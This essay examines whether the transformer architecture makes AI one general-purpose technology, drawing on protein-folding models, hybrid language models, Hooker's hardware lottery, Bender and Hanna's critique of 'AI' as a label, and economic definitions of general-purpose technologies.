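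*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that uses attention throughout but is far from a standard transformer. Its input is the protein's sequence aligned with those of related proteins from other organisms. Residues that tend to change together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table of vectors for the aligned sequences and another with a vector for every pair of residues. A protein with 300 residues has 90,000 pair vectors, whereas a standard transformer would keep 300 vectors and recompute the relations between them in each layer.

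The pair vectors have to describe a shape that can exist. If residues i and k are 5 ångströms apart, and k and j are 6 apart, then i and j must be between 1 and 11 apart. AlphaFold's "triangle updates" are designed to help the network respect such constraints. Leaving out normalisation and some scaling, one of them changes the vector z for the pair i, j as follows:

z(i, j) ← z(i, j) + Σₖ a(i, k) b(j, k)

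where a and b are learned functions of the pair vectors, and the sum covers every third residue k. For 300 residues this means 27 million combinations. A second kind of update uses attention, with an extra term in each score for the third side of the triangle. Jumper and colleagues found that either kind alone was enough for high accuracy, and that the two together were better. Attention was therefore not indispensable to this part of the network.

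The last part of AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a position and orientation in space. It uses a form of attention whose scores depend partly on distances between three-dimensional points, so rotating the whole protein does not change the scores.

AlphaFold 3 dropped much of this last part. It extends prediction to DNA, RNA, drug molecules and ions, for which a description based on amino acids does not work well. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, a diffusion model that starts from random atom positions and gradually corrects them. The model has no built-in rule about rotation and is instead trained on molecules in random orientations. The group had already found that simplifying the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only modestly.

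AlphaFold 3 reduced the processing of related sequences to four blocks but kept 48 blocks of pair processing largely unchanged. It therefore handles more kinds of molecule with less specialised machinery than its predecessor, though the triangle updates remain central.

### Protein folding without triangles

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether even triangle updates are necessary for protein folding. The model, developed at Apple, is built entirely from standard transformer blocks, with normalisation adjusted to the noise level much as in DiT. It has no pair vectors, triangle updates or aligned sequences. The largest version, with 3 billion weights, was competitive with the best specialised systems on standard tests, and a version with 100 million weights achieved about 90% of its performance.

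SimpleFold's results are good evidence that a general design can predict protein structures, but specialised designs contributed to its training. About 160,000 of its training structures came from experiments, and around 9 million more were predictions from other models, chiefly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which both use triangle updates. DeiT similarly benefited from training on a convolutional teacher's predictions. SimpleFold also takes its description of the amino-acid sequence from a pretrained protein language model with 3 billion weights, and it limits some of its attention to nearby residues. It is still unknown whether standard blocks could have reached this accuracy from experimental structures alone.

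Other researchers still use triangle operations. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) combines a plain six-layer transformer with blocks that follow AlphaFold's pair processing. *Triangles Are All You Need* (2026) keeps the triangle operations but makes their computation grow more slowly than the cube of the protein's length.

### Robot control

RT-2 started as a vision-language model that answered questions about pictures. Google DeepMind trained it further on recordings of a robot arm, with each movement written as a short string of numbers giving the arm's change in position and rotation, the opening of the gripper, and whether to stop. Each continuous quantity is rounded to one of 256 levels. If the arm could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each level would cover about 0.8 millimetres. The model predicts these numbers the same way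 it predicts words, so the transformer needs no new parts.

Most demonstrations of walking robots do not use vision, according to Deva Ramanan and colleagues in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a white paper with contributions from ten sets of researchers. The robots' controllers respond to the state of the joints, partly because a small network can do this quickly. Yilun Du describes systems in which one model generates a visual plan and a separate controller turns it into movements. A shared token format makes it easier to reuse what a model learned from the web, but robots still need fast and precise control.

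### How multimodal models take in images

Most open multimodal models still use a Vision Transformer as a separate encoder. The models examined in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) all cut pictures into patches 14 pixels wide. Among them, Google's Gemma 3 cuts a picture of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, and InternVL3.5 cuts one of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024. Qwen2.5-VL limits attention to windows 112 pixels wide in 28 of its encoder's 32 blocks and uses full attention in the other four, a compromise similar to Swin's.

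The models also differ in how they use the encoder's output. *Revisiting Change VQA in Remote Sensing* (2026) compares two generations of Qwen on pairs of satellite pictures. Qwen3-VL adds visual information to the language model at several depths, while Qwen3.5 adds it only at the start, and the main network does the remaining processing. The newer design is more uniform in this respect, though it still has a vision encoder.

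Developers of the leading closed models disclose much less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a transformer-style model that predicts the next token, but withheld its size and further details of its architecture, citing competition and safety. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 described mixture-of-experts transformers with native support for text, images and sound, but did not give their dimensions. Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3 said that the models accept images but did not explain how they process them. The detailed evidence that one design has spread across modalities therefore comes mostly from open models.

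### Language models with less attention

Some language models have moved away from the standard transformer. A full-attention layer has to store a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. In Qwen3.5, three out of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet instead. *TokenGate* (2026) explains that these layers have no softmax attention weights and summarise all earlier tokens in a fixed-size matrix.

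The simplest method of this kind, linear attention, adds each new value to the matrix under its key. Similar keys then interfere with one another. Gated DeltaNet first checks what the matrix already returns for the key, and writes only the difference. For a matrix S, key k and value v, the update is

S ← αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

where α controls how much of the old content remains and β how strongly the layer writes. Suppose that S returns 2 for some key of length 1, the new value is 5, and α and β are both 1. The matrix will then return 5 for that key, whereas simple addition would have given 7. To read from the matrix, the layer multiplies it by a query.

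A fixed-size matrix cannot keep every detail of a long text, so the remaining quarter of the layers use full attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training such models, reports that three linear layers to each full one gave the lowest prediction error in tests. An equal split used more memory than necessary, and a seven-to-one ratio weakened recall. Three teams independently arrived at the three-to-one ratio, which cuts the memory for keys and values to about a quarter.

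The guide also reports that removing the linear layers raised perplexity more than 35,000-fold, while removing the full-attention layers raised it about 82-fold. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear layers, but the model clearly doesn't rely on attention alone. The linear layers also contain a short convolution, which covers four tokens in the configurations listed in *ArchSpace* (2026).

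These hybrids also process images. *Just MLPs* (2026) describes two routes by which visual information reaches later words in Qwen3.5. The linear layers write it into their matrices, and the full-attention layers retrieve it directly from the image tokens. The effect of blocking either route varied greatly from layer to layer.

Other developers have made different compromises. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 2 combines attention with Mamba layers. OLMo3, an open language model, uses attention in every layer but limits three out of four to the most recent 4,096 tokens, as *ArchSpace* also records. The transformer began with text, so these changes to language models weaken the idea that one fixed design is taking over everything. The models all still stack layers that act on tokens, and some of those layers use full attention.

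### Neural operators for physics

Many models of physical systems have no attention. A neural operator learns to turn one function into another, such as the present flow of a fluid into its flow a moment later. Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced an influential type in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). Each layer computes

v(x) ← σ(Wv(x) + F⁻¹(R · F(v))(x))

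Here v(x) is a vector at each point x in space, and the Fourier transform F splits v into waves of different frequencies. The layer keeps only the lowest frequencies, multiplies each by its own learned matrix in R, and converts the result back with F⁻¹. W is another learned matrix that acts on each point separately, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

As in self-attention, every point can affect every other in a single layer, but the weights that mix the points are the same for every input, as in MLP-Mixer. The design assumes that broad, smooth patterns carry most of the information, which fits many fluids better than sentences. The learned weights apply to frequencies rather than grid points, so the same network can run on a finer grid. One network trained on a 64 by 64 grid ran on a 256 by 256 grid without further training. A Vision Transformer needs its position vectors adjusted for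 a similar change.

### The hardware lottery

A design may become popular because it is better, more convenient, or both. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential methods for training deep convolutional networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow at the large matrix multiplications involved. Progress came in the 2000s, mostly from graphics processors developed for video games rather than from new methods. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

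An idea may also be held back because it runs poorly on existing hardware. Capsule networks are an alternative to convolution, meant to better handle rotated objects and the relations between parts and wholes. Hooker cites a 2019 study that found they run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and TPUs. Developing a new chip for such an idea typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers had little reason to try.

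Transformers suit current chips well because almost all their arithmetic is matrix multiplication and training can process every token of a sequence at once. Dosovitskiy and colleagues wrote that keeping close to the original transformer let them use efficient implementations from language processing "almost out of the box". Peebles and Xie also counted shared training methods among the benefits of a common architecture. Popular designs attract better code and chips, which can make those designs more popular still. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect better designs that lack efficient hardware.

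The hardware lottery does not fully explain why transformers replaced convolutional networks. Convolutional networks were the first great success of graphics processors, and they still match transformers on ImageNet when given similar resources. Current chips favour both architectures over capsule networks. The transformer's advantage over convolution was mainly the code, experience and investment that came with language models.

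Developers also write special code for unusual designs when the benefit is large enough. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) provides a faster implementation of AlphaFold's triangle attention, and the earlier FastFold project cut AlphaFold's training time from 11 days to 67 hours. Gated DeltaNet also needed its own code, which crashed during training, as *What Broke & Why* describes. Writing such code takes time, but this has not stopped either design from spreading. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

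Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a neglected idea would have succeeded on different hardware. A direct test would require giving a rival architecture the same years of engineering as the transformer. Without such a test, the transformer's popularity shows that it is good enough for many purposes and convenient to build on, but not that it is the best design for any of them.

### The argument from brain anatomy

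In July 2026, Jaeho Seol, an independent researcher, used the hardware lottery in a broader attack on using one architecture for everything. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues from neuroscience and philosophy rather than from an experiment.

Seol's argument starts from the structure of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. For more than a century, anatomists have divided the cortex into areas based on the types, density and layering of their cells. The first visual area has an especially thick fourth layer, which receives detailed spatial input, while an area that detects motion has a different balance of layers. Seol infers that different mental functions need different structures, and that larger copies of one structure are not a substitute.

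He then argues that AI once followed this principle but gave it up. Convolutional networks learned from relatively few images because their design reflected the structure of images. Transformers removed that structure and made up for it with more data, which researchers accepted because graphics processors made it easy. In his view, the transformer resembles the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links the elements of an experience and recalls them from partial cues. He proposes using it as one module alongside a convolutional network for vision and separate components for hearing, working memory and choosing actions.

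Seol concedes that transformers work on images and sound, that anatomy alone does not reveal what a brain area computes, and that chips modelled on the brain have not been shown to outperform graphics processors on current AI models. He also accepts that the same function can exist in different materials. His case therefore depends on showing that certain functions need certain structures. Differences between brain areas are only indirect evidence of this, because brains also have to save energy, grow from a single cell and keep their connections short. Some of their specialisation may meet those needs and have no counterpart in a computer.

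The cortex may also be less specialised than Seol's account suggests. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in *Nature* in 2000 that they redirected visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. The type of input had shaped much of the area's function, but its original structure still seemed to matter. Seol also notes that some circuits repeat throughout the cortex, and cites neuroscientists who describe it as themes and variations.

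In AI, parts with the same design can process information differently. With the right weights, an attention layer can carry out a convolution, and the original Vision Transformer developed both local and wide-ranging attention heads. In some joint models, experts learn to specialise by modality. Seol replies that these experts are copies of one template and differ only in their weights. This reply is weak for vision, because different weights can make the same template perform very different operations. It is stronger for working memory, because a standard transformer has no fixed-size state that it updates with each token. Qwen3.5 adds such a state, which makes it more like the mixed systems that Seol recommends.

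Protein folding also gives each side some support. AlphaFold 2 made its breakthrough with an architecture designed for the problem and relatively few experimental examples, as Seol's argument would predict. SimpleFold later came close to its performance with standard transformer blocks, but most of its training data came from specialised models. This suggests that specialised architecture is most valuable when data is scarce. To show that it is still necessary when data is plentiful, someone would have to build Seol's proposed system and compare it with a transformer that uses the same amount of compute.

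### Disagreement among vision researchers

*Visual General Intelligence*, published in August 2026, contains differing views on the same question. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind expects large video generators to unify computer vision much as language models unified language processing. He points to Veo 3, a Google video model that can outline objects, detect edges and solve simple mazes without being trained for those tasks. His claim is mainly about a training method, predicting or generating large amounts of video, and would not require every part of the network to be a transformer.

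Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg doubts that a bigger transformer, trained by current methods, will be enough for a system that keeps learning from what it sees. He proposes separate parts for perception, memory, a model of the world, and action, and points out that the brain "is not one homogeneous block". Unlike Seol, he accepts that these parts could be trained together, and he says he would be happy to be wrong about the need for them.

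Zhuang Liu, who led the ConvNeXt study, takes a position between these two. He calls image patches "engineering conveniences rather than perceptual primitives", because people see objects and their parts, not squares. Yet he opposes designing better units by hand and expects useful ones to emerge from enough varied data and computing. He suggests that some visual abilities might take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computing and data processing as language pretraining. If so, a general design could learn the right structure, but only with a very large amount of computing and data.

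Kataoka and colleagues conclude that these views do not support a single architecture. Another contributor, Andrew Davison of Imperial College London, expects future chips to spread memory among many small processors with few connections between them. Algorithms that pass messages between neighbouring parts of a problem would suit such chips better than attention between all tokens, so new hardware could favour a different design.

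## The argument that "AI" is a marketing label

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an article for an Oxford research encyclopedia, and in *The AI Con* (Bender and Hanna, 2025), a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Seol and the vision researchers disagree about whether one architecture is enough for AI, but they all assume that the term refers to something. If Bender is right, it makes little sense to ask whether AI is one general-purpose technology, however widely the transformer has spread.

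### Bender's argument

Her argument has five steps:

1. The term began as a label in a funding application. John McCarthy coined it in a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. He needed one name for a varied set of problems, and he wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's neighbouring field.
2. The term still covers diverse and unrelated technologies, and it has no precise definition.
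3. These technologies are separate systems. Some have similar components, but all of them are "purpose-built".
4. Grouping them under one name suggests that a single technology folds proteins, plays chess, translates and holds conversations. Such a technology would seem able to learn almost anything.
5. The people who sell these systems profit from that impression.

The historical claim is sound but proves little about the present, because a name invented to raise money may later come to fit a real category. The Dartmouth proposal did cover a wide range of topics, including programming languages, computational complexity and neural networks. It also contained the conjecture that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. Bender considers this conjecture unfounded, but it gave the topics a common aim.

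More recent history is better evidence. As Bender and Hanna point out, companies that sold transcription, translation, image processing and robotics did not call their products "AI" until the 2010s. In that decade, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) became practical, and investors rushed in. In December 2012, Google agreed to pay $44 million for a company that had no product, only a paper on deep learning by its three founders. This supports the idea that companies adopted the label because it attracted money. But in the following years companies also replaced many older methods for speech, images and translation with neural networks, so the products had more in common by the time companies called them all "AI".

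Bender and Hanna prefer to speak of "automation" and ask what a system automates. They distinguish five kinds: making decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a loan; classification; recommendation; transcription and translation; and generating text and images. These categories describe how systems are used. The same Vision Transformer could sort a family's holiday photographs or help a government identify people in surveillance footage. The categories help identify whom a system might harm, but they don't show how much the systems have in common technically.

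### Three notions of generality

The claim that every system is purpose-built matters most here, because it allows for shared components and still denies that there is one technology. To explain it, Bender distinguishes three notions of generalisation:

- A system works on data other than the data its developers used to build it. Researchers test this by holding back some of their examples.
- One type of algorithm can learn from different kinds of training data. Bender grants that such an algorithm is "general purpose" across tasks, but each system trained with it is still specialised for its own task.
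- A "general learning algorithm" could learn as flexibly as people do. Bender thinks that the pursuit of this goal has damaged both science and society.

The original Vision Transformer is a clear example of one algorithm that can learn from different kinds of data, so Bender can accept nearly everything the 2020 experiment showed.

Bender bases her three notions of generality on a longer list in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a contested term for AI that matches people across most tasks. The paper lists eight notions, including the variety of tasks a system can perform and the variety of data it can take in and produce. Bender's three don't cover a single trained system that performs many tasks. Such a system uses the same weights for every task, so the tasks share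 more than an algorithm, but it doesn't have to learn as flexibly as a person.

Joint models of text and images belong in this gap, as does GPT-3, the 2020 language model that Bender cites. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic from a prompt, without separate training for each task. Bender might reply that a language model has only one purpose, to continue a text, and she does argue that chatbots merely manipulate the form of language. But that purpose is broad enough to include both translating and answering questions, which she lists as functions of separate systems.

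Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a broader criticism that is easier to accept. They coined the term "generality debt" for relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, which is hard when its developers advertise it for every environment. The group recommends that researchers define a specific, measurable kind of generality before calling it desirable.

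### Benchmarks as evidence of general ability

Bender also argues that the evidence for general ability is poor. She relies on *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), which Hanna co-wrote. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After seeing rooms such as "The Carrot Room", he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite test cannot represent all of vision or language, just as the museum cannot contain the whole world.

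They examined ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tests whose full name includes the words "general language understanding". Neither covers its subject systematically. ImageNet's categories come from 12 branches of WordNet, such as mammals, vehicles and furniture. According to location data for the 2011 version, 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 suggestions by colleagues, partly on practical criteria such as licensing. All the tasks were in English and involved classifying a sentence or a pair of sentences. Even so, when a Microsoft model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, the company called it a milestone toward general AI.

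Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a model does well across the tasks it includes, and object only to calling this general understanding. Their objection also applies to the Vision Transformer, since a high ImageNet score does not establish a general ability to see. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla's encoder comparison supports this objection, because higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict which encoders were better at locating objects. But ImageNet can show which of two architectures is better at sorting photographs into its 1,000 categories, and the controlled comparisons mostly used it for that.

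Bender goes further and treats claims that language models can reason as extrapolations from finite tests. This is out of date for mathematics. In 2026, AI models settled old questions in complexity theory that no human had been able to answer, so no benchmark could have contained the solutions. These results show great ability in one field, but not that the same model would do well with images or proteins.

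### The systems on Bender's list

Bender lists technologies to show how diverse AI is, and cites an example of most of them. Her examples are a convenient way to test the claim that these technologies are separate, purpose-built systems.

Bender's examples differ greatly, partly because they span almost 70 years. The oldest is a 1952 machine from Bell Labs that recognised spoken digits by comparing the frequencies in a speaker's voice with stored patterns. It was an analogue circuit, built three years before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. For recommendation, Bender cites Tapestry, a 1992 Xerox system that let people filter their mail using their colleagues' comments. For translation, she cites IBM's 1993 work on estimating how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in another. Her source for chess is a 1990 essay by McCarthy, written when the best programs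 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Her examples for Go and face matching, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and Facebook's DeepFace, were both convolutional networks.

The table compares these examples with leading systems in 2026. Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are open game-playing programs. The last column refers to general joint models, such as those behind chatbots, working without other programs.

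| Task | Bender's example | Leading systems in 2026 | Can a general joint model do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein folding | AlphaFold 2: attention and triangle updates | AlphaFold 3 and similar models: attention, triangle updates and diffusion | Not competitively |
| Chess | Programs that search possible moves | Stockfish: search with a small feed-forward network; Leela Chess Zero: search with a transformer | Yes, but far below the best programs |
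| Go | AlphaGo Zero: search with a convolutional network | KataGo: search with a mainly convolutional network | Yes, but far below the best programs |
| Translation | IBM: tables of word probabilities | Transformer language models | Yes |
| Transcription | Bell Labs: analogue circuit | Transformers, often with some convolution | Yes |
| Recommendation | Tapestry: filters written by users | Tables of learned vectors with feed-forward networks and, increasingly, attention | To some extent, but large services use dedicated systems |
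| Face matching | DeepFace: convolutional network | Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers | To some extent, but dedicated systems are standard |
| Generating text and images | GPT-3: transformer, text only | Transformers, hybrids with less attention, and diffusion transformers | Yes |

Only two of Bender's eight examples, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, use attention. In 2026, attention is central to protein folding, translation, transcription and the generation of text and images, and some leading systems for chess, recommendation and face matching use it too. The technologies on the list are therefore more closely related than her examples suggest.

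Her claim that they are purpose-built is still correct for about half the list. The best systems for protein folding, chess, Go, recommendation and face matching all have their own weights and often their own architecture. For example, DeepMind used the same algorithm and network design in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate copy for each game.

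The claim is wrong for translation, transcription and the generation of text and images, which were no longer separate technologies when Bender wrote her article. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could take in and produce text, images and sound with one set of weights. Joint models can also do these tasks well. General language models were already among the best translation systems at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation.

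Chatbots that can run other programs make the boundaries harder to draw. A chatbot might answer a question about a protein by running AlphaFold, or choose a chess move by running Stockfish. The user uses one product, but a specialised model does the central calculation. Bender's warning about the illusion of a single flexible technology fits this case well, although choosing the right program and interpreting its results are fairly general skills.

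Her list also includes systems that purport to predict from a photograph of a face whether someone is a criminal. Architecture is irrelevant here, because a design that works well for other images does not make this task sensible. A Vision Transformer could learn to sort such photographs by their labels and might score better than chance, but it would probably be picking up differences in how the photographs were taken, or in whom the police arrest.

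### Defences of "AI" as a category

Some reviewers of *The AI Con* have defended the word "AI". The blog post *"The AI Con" Con* proposes defining it as "a computer that performs cognitive tasks similar to those of humans". The post adds that hardly any words have precise definitions, and that people still know things and bombs still explode even though people disagree about how to define "knowledge" and "explosion".

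This is a good reply to the claim that a term without a precise definition refers to nothing. The proposed definition is less successful, because arithmetic is a cognitive task and, as Bender and Hanna observe, nobody sells calculators as AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer better criteria, which Bender discusses. They ask whether a task takes a person creative effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly (such as by learning from examples) rather than from explicit instructions, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. A calculator fails the second test because it follows explicit instructions, whereas AlphaFold and GPT-3 learned from examples and do things that would take a person a great deal of training.

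A category can be coherent without being a single technology. Most people find the word "medicine" useful, though it covers both vaccines and surgery, and a successful vaccine trial is no evidence about whether an operation is safe. Similarly, "AI" can name a real group of systems even though success in one is weak evidence about another. The defenders are therefore right that the word refers to something, but as Bender argues, that something is not a single technology.

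In The India Forum's *Sharp on Industry, Thin on Science* (2025), the physicist Suvrat Raju agrees that "artificial intelligence" is ill-defined and that companies use it as a marketing label, especially for programs said to predict people's behaviour. But he defends the technology, objecting that the book leaves out the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which was partly for progress on protein folding. He notes that this progress drew on algorithms first developed for processing language. His example shows that an advance in one of these fields can help another, which would be surprising if the technologies were unrelated. It does not show that they are the same system, since AlphaFold also needed triangle updates and its own training data.

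Raju also describes experiments in which researchers trained a model only on written records of the board game Othello. The model learned to predict moves and developed an internal representation of the game. This is further evidence that predicting the next item in a sequence is a versatile way to learn, even though the model could only play Othello.

After attending a panel on the book, the economist Brad DeLong complained in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (DeLong, 2025) that the speakers agreed on what AI is not but offered almost no account of what it is. He shares their dislike of the term and uses "MAMLM", short for "modern advanced machine-learning models", instead. But he thinks sceptics need to explain what these models are and why their results have impressed so many people. A list of the tasks companies have automated does not explain this. A technical explanation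 would have to include neural networks, large datasets and, in many cases, the transformer.

The media scholar Luke Munn calls AI a marketing term as much as a distinct set of architectures and techniques (*Is AI a con?*, 2025). This fits the evidence from Bender's list better than calling AI only one or the other.

### "Foundation model" and homogenisation

Researchers have also looked for more exact names. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it for failing to convey that the models were unfinished and needed adapting before use. It also rejected "language model" as too narrow, and "pretrained model" because that term described the training but not how much the models had changed AI research and products. The objection to "general-purpose" is weaker now, because developers do much of the adapting before release and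 users can do more by writing instructions. European law has since adopted "general-purpose AI model", as the next section explains.

The group described the history of AI as one of increasing homogenisation, by which they meant that the same methods come to serve more and more applications. They identified three stages:

| Stage | What different applications share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The learning algorithm | Logistic regression, a simple method of predicting probabilities |
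| Deep learning | The architecture | Convolutional networks |
| Foundation models | The trained model itself | GPT-3 |

The Vision Transformer belongs to the second stage because it extended a shared architecture from text to images. Joint models belong to the third. The third stage also makes the term "purpose-built" harder to apply. If a company adapts BERT for a search engine and again for sorting complaints, it has built two products for two purposes, but most of the work went into the model they share.

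Improvements and defects in a shared model affect every product built on it. Suppose that three employers use screening programs that each reject 10% of good applicants. All three will reject the same good applicant 0.1% of the time if the programs' errors are independent, but 10% of the time if the programs share a model and make identical errors.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether this happens in practice. Sharing training data made repeated failures for the same people more common. The results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended on how the researchers adapted it to each task. A shared model therefore does not always lead to shared errors, and a shared architecture presumably doesn't either.

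Other criticism concerns power and the loss of alternatives. Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, warns that a few very large models could replace many specialised ones and shift control over AI to the few corporations that own them. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) argues that homogenisation oversimplifies AI development and locks in one approach, which Hooker fears hardware can also do.

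The word "foundation" also drew objections as soon as the Stanford report appeared. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models "castles in the air" because their language had no grounding in perception or action. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, long-standing critics of deep learning, argued in *The Gradient* that the models were too unreliable to build on. The Stanford group had partly anticipated this objection. They chose the word to stress the importance of stability and safety, and wrote that they did not yet know whether the foundation was trustworthy, although the name can suggest that it is.

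The term "foundation model" also has unclear boundaries. *Computer Audition* (2024), a survey of machine listening, notes that researchers had long reused networks pretrained on ImageNet for other tasks. If homogenisation is the criterion, those older networks are foundation models too. The term still has an advantage over "AI" because it implies two things people can check, that a model learned from broad data and that developers have adapted it to many tasks.

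### Who gains from the word

Engineers can test whether one model can translate, transcribe and draw, but they can't learn from those tests who benefits from calling all these systems "AI". If a joint model did everything on Bender's list, a company could still use that success to sell an unreliable program for setting bail. Some systems could also be excellent even if every one of them were separate.

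Bender and Hanna are mainly concerned that impressive products lend credibility to poor ones. People who believe that the same intelligence drives a fluent chatbot and a piece of welfare software may be more willing to let the software decide who receives benefits. The book gives the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after a face-matching search wrongly linked his driving-licence photograph to footage of a theft. How well a chatbot writes is no evidence of how often such searches fail, even if both systems contain transformers.

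In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), Bender says that the success of protein-folding models makes it harder to criticise chatbots, because both are called "AI". The shared name can also lead people who are angry about chatbots to distrust a well-tested medical tool. Bender and Hanna try to avoid this. They approve of spell-checkers and of software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan to examine closely. A review from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) praises them for not treating all machine learning alike.

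The label attracts investors as well as customers. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender told National Geographic that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money". Her encyclopedia article cites an estimate that private investment in AI reached about $151 billion in 2024. The figure doesn't show whether the word misled investors or whether they invested because they expected the products to make money.

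Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a clearer example of commercial interests shaping a definition. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But according to reports from December 2024, under its agreement with Microsoft, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Some critics think that Bender and Hanna's view of who gains conflicts with their view of what the technology can do. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon argues that they cannot claim both that language models do not work and that the models are taking work from translators and illustrators. The two claims are compatible if buyers care more about price than quality, or if employers blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. The essay has a stronger case against Bender's 2024 remark that a language model's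 correct answers are pure chance and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 Ball, because a toy that gives random answers could not credibly replace a translator, however cheap it was.

Some experiments suggest that the term "artificial intelligence" affects people's judgement. In 2022, Markus Langer and colleagues reported that describing the same kinds of decision-making system with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", changed how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. In 2024, Mesut Cicek and colleagues found that mentioning "artificial intelligence" in product descriptions made consumers less willing to buy, especially when the product was expensive or risky.

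## General-purpose technology in economics and law

Economists want to know whether AI will raise productivity across many industries, as electricity did. European legislators defined generality to decide which developers of AI models would have special legal duties. Neither group made a shared architecture part of its definition.

### The economists' three criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard account of general-purpose technologies in 1995. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's restatement, such a technology spreads to most sectors (pervasiveness), keeps getting better and so keeps lowering users' costs (improvement), and makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce (innovation spawning).

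Electricity has all three, though its effects took decades to appear. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. Meanwhile, power stations produced electricity more and more cheaply. At first, many factories used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The greater benefit came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Manufacturers, not the power companies, had to work out these changes.

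Bresnahan and Trajtenberg came closest to addressing design when they wrote that a general-purpose technology performs some generic function. For the steam engine, this was continuous rotary motion, which could drive a pump, a loom or a ship. The equivalent for machine learning might be prediction from examples. Transformers do this, but so do convolutional networks and state-space models, so even this idea does not single out one architecture.

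### Patents and job postings

The traditional way to look for general-purpose technologies is to study patents. Later patents cite earlier ones, so the citations show roughly where an invention proved useful. If sᵢ is the share of a patent's citations that come from field i, its generality is

G = 1 − Σᵢ sᵢ²

A patent with ten citations, all from medicine, scores 0. If four come from medicine, three from optics and three from vehicles, it scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.66.

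The US Patent and Trademark Office used a simpler measure in *Inventing AI* (2020). Its economists trained a machine-learning model to identify AI inventions among American patents, then counted the technology subclasses in which they appeared. The share of subclasses containing AI inventions rose from about a tenth in 1976 to more than 42% in 2018. Most of that increase happened before the transformer was introduced, and the office's definition of AI included planning systems, evolutionary algorithms and methods of processing stored knowledge. This is evidence that AI in the broad sense is pervasive, but the inventions had no common design.

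Citations take years to accumulate, and *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) objects that existing tests rely on hindsight and so give managers results too late. The study instead used online job postings, which show what skills employers want now, and checked this approach against the patent methods. Among the emerging technologies it compared, a cluster made up of machine learning and related data science was "relatively likely" to be general-purpose. This is a ranking, and a technology can rank above the others without meeting all three criteria. The study also appeared only 16 months after the Vision Transformer, when employers hiring for machine learning wanted people who knew many methods.

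### Task exposure and actual use

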